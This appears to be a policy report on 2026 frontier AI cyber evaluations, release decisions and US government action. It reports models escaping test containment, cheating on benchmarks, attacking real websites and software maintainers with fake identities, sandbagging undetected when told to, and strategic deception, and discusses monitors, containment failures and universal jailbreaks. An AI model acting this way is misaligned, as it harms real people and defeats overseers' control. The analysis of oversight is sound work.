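The models also left messages for one another and shared discoveries, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Most of the messages were about tasks that may have been impossible. There were 198 tasks, about 22% of the benchmark, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed.

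Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the benchmark also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An outage followed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, a day before the models got out again. CSIS criticises the company for patching the immediate flaws and carrying on. This seems fair, because OpenAI had treated the activity as a fault in one service when the models were looking for ways out.

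#### Anthropic

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Reuters reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three incidents and attributed them to an outside supplier's test environment. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it broke into a real website with the same name (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, treating the upload as part of the simulation.

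#### AISI

AISI had opened the internet connection so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

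AISI found several contributing causes. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules. Nobody had told the models which uses of the internet were off limits. But some models went outside the task's scope even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol did so in 1 of 35. The Mythos 5 figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

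Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected the companies' disclosures were publicity for powerful products. AISI's account makes that less plausible, because AISI sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes.

#### Did the models know the targets were real?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

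This weakens the defence that a model misbehaves in a test only because it knows nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is also ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they had noticed the test.

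### What the testers paused and changed

| Tester | Internet access during the test | Main pause or delay after the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but models got round the controls | Delayed some training of its most advanced models |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and internal ones briefly |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Stopped its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months |

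AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, when it published AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had made the three changes it promised in August:

- Internet access is no longer standard in cyber tests. Staff must justify it each time, and finer network controls limit what a model can reach.
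- Monitors watch a run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only after data had left its systems.
- Test designers assume that a model may exceed its instructions and limit in advance what it could affect. They also check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for incidents it might have missed (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

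OpenAI had to stop again in the autumn. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. AISI's pause was much longer but covered only its riskiest cyber tests. OpenAI had good reason for a wider pause, because its models had learned to probe their surroundings and message one another during training, before the July tests began. The September lapse also suggests that OpenAI's summer repairs were incomplete.

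OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. AISI took about an hour to end its runs in July. But a fast stop is useful only if monitoring is also fast, and noticing the problem took much longer than stopping it. AISI's models had been acting on real targets for up to three days before the alert, and OpenAI's had been online for 11 days.

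### Isolation or realism

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about new flaws and study their targets. A model in a sealed sandbox can't do any of this, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with it. CSIS argues that, after the recent failures, testers should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly.

Isolation also makes some results more accurate. A model without internet access cannot cheat by looking up answers, as models did on Cybench. Testers can restore some realism by putting copies of common tools and websites inside the sandbox. The sandbox would still lack most of the real internet's unpredictability, but that probably matters little for a standard hacking task.

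Even a narrow opening needs close supervision, as the case of OpenAI's software service showed. If three independent barriers each stopped 90% of escape attempts, one attempt in 1,000 would get through, and a model that made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting out at least once. Larger token budgets allow more attempts, and OpenAI's models improved their chances further by sharing what they found. Testers who raise a budget to get a more accurate score should therefore strengthen containment at the same time.

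AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This standard is right for nearly all cyber tests. A tester might still justify open access to answer a specific question, such as how well a model gathers information about a target, if a person watches the test and anyone the model might affect has given permission. Scores from before and after a change in test conditions are not directly comparable, so testers should rerun at least one older model under the new conditions.

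### A checklist for judging a reported score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide by practitioners, advises basing a test's design on a threat model. Readers can also start with the threat model when assessing a test.

- What attack does the task represent, and who would carry it out?
- Did the test measure ability or behaviour? The safety evaluations in Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) measure whether a model responds in the right way. A model can do well on those by refusing, whatever its ability.
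- Which version of the model did the testers use, which safeguards remained, and how often did it refuse?
- How many attempts did it get, and was the score still rising when the tokens ran out?
- Could the model have seen the answers in training or found them during the test?
- How many records of successes and failures did people read, and what did they do about cheating?
- Is the score so close to 0% or 100% that it gives only a limit?
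- What could the model reach outside the test, and did earlier models have the same access?

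## How developers turn results into release decisions

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or an internal committee decide whether to release a model. Outside testers can influence the decision but have no veto. Since 2025, worrying test results have mostly led these companies to add safeguards or to limit a model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users, and less often to delay a release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public.

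### Who writes, reviews and decides

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and, every three to six months, a risk report covering all the models it has deployed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), subject experts at the company draft the risk report. They ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

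Models often come out between risk reports. When one does, the experts write up their findings and collect internal comments, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the latest risk assessment.

Anthropic's formal outside reviewers receive the risk report after executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so their criticism can more easily affect the next decision than the current one. The company says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board sees the report. It is required to commission a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but since April 2026 it has also let the trust request one.

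OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which assesses how well the protections work. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it explained that an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the Safeguards Report because the full version could help attackers.

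It is less clear who prepares the full assessment for that panel. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, different people are responsible for cyber and biology, so the full assessment depends heavily on how well Jain and the Safety Advisory Group combine the findings from each area.

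Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so that a model gets a closer look before it reaches that level. If a model does reach it, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model.

All three companies use outside findings as evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside experts as one of many sources for risk assessments, along with the company's own evaluations, published research and experience with earlier models. Anthropic says outside evaluators' results contribute to its launch decisions. But none of the three has promised that a particular outside result will stop a launch, so outside testers have to persuade people inside the company.

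### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

Most of these procedures were developed for public release, but a company's own staff may use a model for weeks before then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

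In November 2026, OpenAI made it a general rule to check models earlier in development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the main protection is containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Before and during staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and watches it closely. At release, it adds protections against misuse by customers.

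OpenAI is also adopting safety cases, and wants to use them for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past incidents.

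To make a safety case, a developer needs more than test results. For a model with strong hacking ability, the developer might have to show that attackers can't get the model to help them, that monitors would notice if they did, and that nobody can steal the model. Capability tests contribute to the argument by showing how much harm would follow if these protections failed. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

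Anthropic took a smaller step in this direction in February 2026. Before giving staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, which it had never done before. The model passed, though 24 hours is a short time to look for rare behaviour. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions, and that using the model had exposed weaknesses in the company's safety processes.

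### The options between release and refusal

Developers can choose among several kinds of release, and often combine them.

| Option | Who can use the full ability | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Everyone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Little protection if testers underestimated the model |
| Release with classifiers | Nobody, unless they get past the classifiers | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Jailbreaks, and interruptions to legitimate work |
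| Split release | Vetted users, while the public gets a restricted version | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | One jailbreak could open the public version to everyone |
| Trusted access only | Vetted users | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Defenders outside the programme go without |
| Delay | Nobody outside the company for now | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Rivals may release a similar model first |
| Internal use only | Staff | A research model involved in the Hugging Face attack | The model can still cause harm, and outsiders may not know it exists |

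Developers usually compromise by using classifiers to block dangerous requests, but these requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

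A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving the user a weaker model's answer when the classifier flags a request. A security researcher whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a worse answer instead of none, so the developer can use a more sensitive classifier. Trusted access restores the full model to the people who need it most, such as hospital researchers and software maintainers, but the company must vet them and watch for stolen accounts.

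### The main cases

| Model | Result against the threshold | Decision | Part played by outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with known weapons | Release with classifiers | Attacks by AISI and CAISI led to safeguard changes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI could not rule out High in biology | Release with classifiers | AISI and CAISI findings led to fixes |
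| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic had no cyber threshold | Trusted access only | Anthropic based the decision on its own cyber findings |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High in cyber, below Critical | Release with classifiers | AISI broke the cyber safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Below the threshold for novel weapons, with doubts | Split release | METR agreed with Anthropic on automated research |
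| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cyber | Delay, then release with limited cyber access | Outside tests added evidence, but OpenAI acted first on its own |

### 2025: stronger protection without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with known weapons. But the model had provided a substantial benefit in small planning trials, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with classifiers aimed at biological and chemical weapons and with stronger protection against theft. It did not require these safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

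OpenAI made much the same decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as having reached High capability in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI says it had already published plans in June for stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts, as its models approached that level. In August, Google also added protections as a precaution when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met an early alert threshold for weapons-related knowledge.

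The precaution soon became routine. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High cyber risk.

### April 2026: one model withheld and another released

Anthropic's testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Its policy did not require these limits, and its biological findings were not the reason for them, since it expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even under a general release.

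OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month. AISI found that the two models performed similarly on its cyber tasks. OpenAI had rated its models High for cyber capability since February, a level that allows release once safeguards are in place.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed more than AISI's scores indicate. Mythos Preview turned known browser flaws into complete attacks far more often, a skill close to the one that worried Anthropic. The companies also differed in how far they would rely on safeguards. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards with each launch, while Anthropic wanted to develop better ones before releasing such a model to everyone.

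AISI's findings raise doubts about OpenAI's choice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, one method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked on long tasks where the model used tools. When a company justifies a release by its safeguards, testing them matters as much as testing the model's ability.

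Anthropic's approach also had drawbacks. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start, but smaller organisations outside it had to wait for fixes to reach them. The head start was temporary, because open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability and many attackers could expect similar help by the autumn.

### June 2026: one model in two forms

Anthropic offered its next major model in two configurations, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Everyone else could use Fable 5, whose classifiers block advanced work in cybersecurity and biology.

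In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a Fable classifier goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal by default, but can choose to have Opus answer instead.

This design let Anthropic measure clearly what the public would gain. On cyber tests, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers caught the requests. An attacker would therefore gain little from Fable 5 that was not already available, but much more if they defeated the classifiers. After internal and external attacks on the cyber safeguards, Anthropic judged that breaking them was extremely difficult but possible.

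In biology, Anthropic restricted the model despite judging it to be below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic thought the model couldn't replace most world-class experts, because it was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but that it could still speed up a skilled team and materially raise the team's chances of success. Besides the new classifiers, Anthropic started a trusted access programme for beneficial biological research.

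The card identifies two weaknesses in the arrangement. Anthropic put wide coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, and left reducing false alarms until later. It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model, which classifiers don't prevent. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this.

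METR tested the model before release and supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The system card doesn't present any outside test as the reason for the split.

### August and September 2026: a Critical model reaches the public

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber ability, it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

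On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not given a launch date in August, so outsiders cannot tell how long the testing delayed the release.

OpenAI further restricted the most dangerous part of Astra, its most advanced cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get these features at first. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

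#### The evidence for release

OpenAI's case rested on evidence that Astra was harder to misuse and less likely to act without permission. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, on prompts that testers had designed to succeed. Even at 8.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success:

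1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, account monitoring and stricter refusals for suspicious users. It also checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can stop a task partway through. These checks take a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its internal training and testing increased the computing used for that work by roughly 20%.

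OpenAI tested for unauthorised behaviour by recreating the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with decoy targets. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later revised the system card to caution that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

Another finding weakened the case for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without being detected. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted, and its other tests suggested that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol. Even so, the finding makes low scores and clean test results somewhat less reassuring.

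#### Biology and the outside tests

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to Astra for biology. To assess whether Astra reached the Critical level, it used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the provisional mark on all four. On one, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, almost the same as Sol's 0.529. OpenAI said three of the marks were difficult to set, and it used a survey of 14 outside experts to help choose them.

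SecureBio recorded a score of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, its highest yet. The score is consistent with OpenAI rating the model below its Critical level, because the test covers practical troubleshooting, while the Critical level concerns the design of new threats. OpenAI is preparing for a model that reaches that level, and brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to work out which abilities to watch.

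OpenAI relied more on its own experts' tests than on outside cyber tests when it decided whether to apply the Critical rating. Irregular, an outside tester, had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Developers use thresholds to decide when to act, but the thresholds are a poor guide to whether the public will get a model. OpenAI publicly released a model at its highest cyber rating, while Anthropic withheld one that crossed no cyber threshold.

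### The other autumn releases

By September, it had become common for developers to limit access to more capable configurations of their models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the analyst firm Futurum's account of the launch, says that the most cyber-capable configurations of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were all behind separate access tiers. Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos 5.1.

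The November releases continued the pattern. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 for general use alongside Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page, and released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month.

GPT-6.2 Astra has beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, but OpenAI has already rated the Astra line Critical, so the result does little to help it decide how to release the next version. A new attempt to break the safeguards would help more. It is unclear whether outside findings changed the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI released their November models.

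Google released Gemini 4 in the autumn. Under Google DeepMind's procedure, if the model reached a dangerous level of cyber or biological capability, the company would need an adequate safety case for each such capability before general release. It is unclear whether an outside test changed the release decision for Gemini 4.

### Fixes that followed outside tests

Outside testers have had their clearest effect on safeguards and ordinary security flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of manipulating the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had missed the attack, and they fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

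Meanwhile, AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies and extra training for its classifiers. It had given AISI unusually good access, including prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of the model that monitored for misuse.

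Anthropic described similar work that month, in which CAISI and AISI tested early versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and found ways past them. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking a single method. That kind of repair is more useful because attackers can easily vary a blocked method.

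A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it can defeat several protections at once. Suppose a model's refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a separate classifier stops 95%. If the two fail independently, 5 requests in 1,000 get through. But if one method gets past both, nearly every request by someone who knows it will succeed. Average refusal rates do not reveal this weakness, but a skilled attacker may find it in a few days.

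These examples also show that safeguard tests can lead to action faster than capability tests. Unlike a high score on a hacking test, a jailbreak report gives engineers a specific fault to fix and a way to check the fix. Developers should still let the original tester attack the fixed version, because a patch may block only the reported example.

### Whether tests have stopped a release

Mythos Preview is the best example of testing that stopped a general release, leaving aside releases that the US government limited by order or request. Anthropic ran the decisive tests itself. OpenAI's evaluations delayed Astra. Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model stopped because of failures that the planned tests had missed and that appeared only during use.

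Outside testers have come closest to stopping a release when they tested unfinished models. In 2025, Apollo Research found so much strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic continued training and released a later version. The concern was deception rather than weapons or hacking, but the case shows how an outside finding can stop one version of a model without preventing the release of a later one.

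The public record may understate the influence of tests. Companies rarely announce the models they abandon, and a worrying result during training may lead to changes long before anyone plans a launch. But most of the record comes from the companies, which have reasons to publicise cautious decisions and say less about warnings they overruled, so it may also overstate that influence.

Developers say that stopping releases is not the main purpose of testing. Under OpenAI's framework, release depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a dangerous ability leads first to more safeguards, and to delay if they are not ready. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing development or release in cases its policy does not cover, and that it can do so whenever it sees fit. It also argues that its test results matter less once strong safeguards are in place.

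This is a reasonable way to handle abilities that defenders and medical researchers also need. Permanently withholding every capable hacking model would leave many organisations with worse tools while other developers caught up. But this approach makes safety depend mostly on the safeguards, and the companies that judge those safeguards also profit from the launch. Commercial pressure on the schedule has long been a concern. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

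The developers' answer would be more convincing if they said before testing which safeguard failures would delay a launch. For example, a company could promise not to release a model while an outside tester has a working universal jailbreak for its most dangerous abilities. This rule would sometimes delay a useful product over a flaw that few attackers could find, but it would give outside testers a definite role in the decision and leave the company to judge the wider risks and benefits.

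## How the US government has used test results

The US government has no licensing system for AI models, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. President Trump had just signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking ability, and officials acted in both cases before the rules for that review were ready. They finished the rules in August but did not publish them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a government review before its release in September.

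### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capability. The NSA director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its model scored.

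Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The partners can use this early access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

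Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not set how long partners have the model before the public does. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March and allowed the full 30 days could give it to partners on 31 March. If public release followed two weeks later, it would fall on 14 April, 44 days after the review began.

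Trump's order requires no safeguard or delay for models labeled "covered", so the NSA director's decision to apply the label mainly makes a model eligible for review and early access. The order bars officials from treating these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

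Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed a legal basis, such as an existing statute, to impose licensing through the order, and that the order did not invoke one.

#### The May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The draft also had the White House consult NIST's director directly, while the final version has it go through the commerce secretary.

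*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed order as otherwise nearly identical to the draft that Politico published in May. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry but said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

The cut from 90 days to 30 still matters a great deal to a developer. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 90-day review could have delayed one model until the next was nearly ready.

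### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. It had worked with the government to test Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The rule applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

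Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it would comply but objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick that his department appeared to be using export controls on AI in a significant new way.

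#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, he cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach foreign military intelligence.

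Both uses were legally doubtful because customers access these models over the internet and never receive a copy. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

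An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department later withdrew the controls, so the court may never rule on that question.

#### Partial restoration and withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. His second letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks but did not mention any change for Fable 5.

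Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models. They could approve the small group of organisations using Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was a public product, so they had to rely on Anthropic's classifiers.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. The company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, which about 200 firms had been able to use through Project Glasswing earlier in June.

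The withdrawal of the licence requirement was conditional. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### A weakness in safeguards, not a new finding about capability

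Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody has published a new test result showing that the underlying model was more capable than the government had thought. Anthropic had already reported Mythos 5's strong hacking ability when it released the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to older models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

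This comparison was a simple test of uplift. If Anthropic's results are right, older public models already offered an attacker everything the bypass did. Officials could have asked for the comparison before acting, since it required only the Amazon report and access to the older models.

However, Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the public cannot check it against the government's evidence. Mayer Brown cites press reports that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown flaws, while Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, known ones. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon after the shutdown that the government had not published the order or its reasons.

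Officials had a reasonable case for some urgent action, because Anthropic had released a very capable model to the public trusting the safeguards, and someone had got past them. A short pause can be sensible while experts work out how serious a bypass is. But a worldwide licence requirement was a blunt way to get one, and it also cut off access for defenders who were using Mythos 5 with the government's knowledge.

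Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding makes the original order harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

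#### Judging how serious a bypass is

The episode exposed the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
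- how easily an attacker could learn about it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right, and probably on the second. But it might score high on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The overall rating would depend on the weight given to each criterion. Giving the first the most weight would make sense, because a jailbreak that adds no ability is a minor problem even if anyone can use it.

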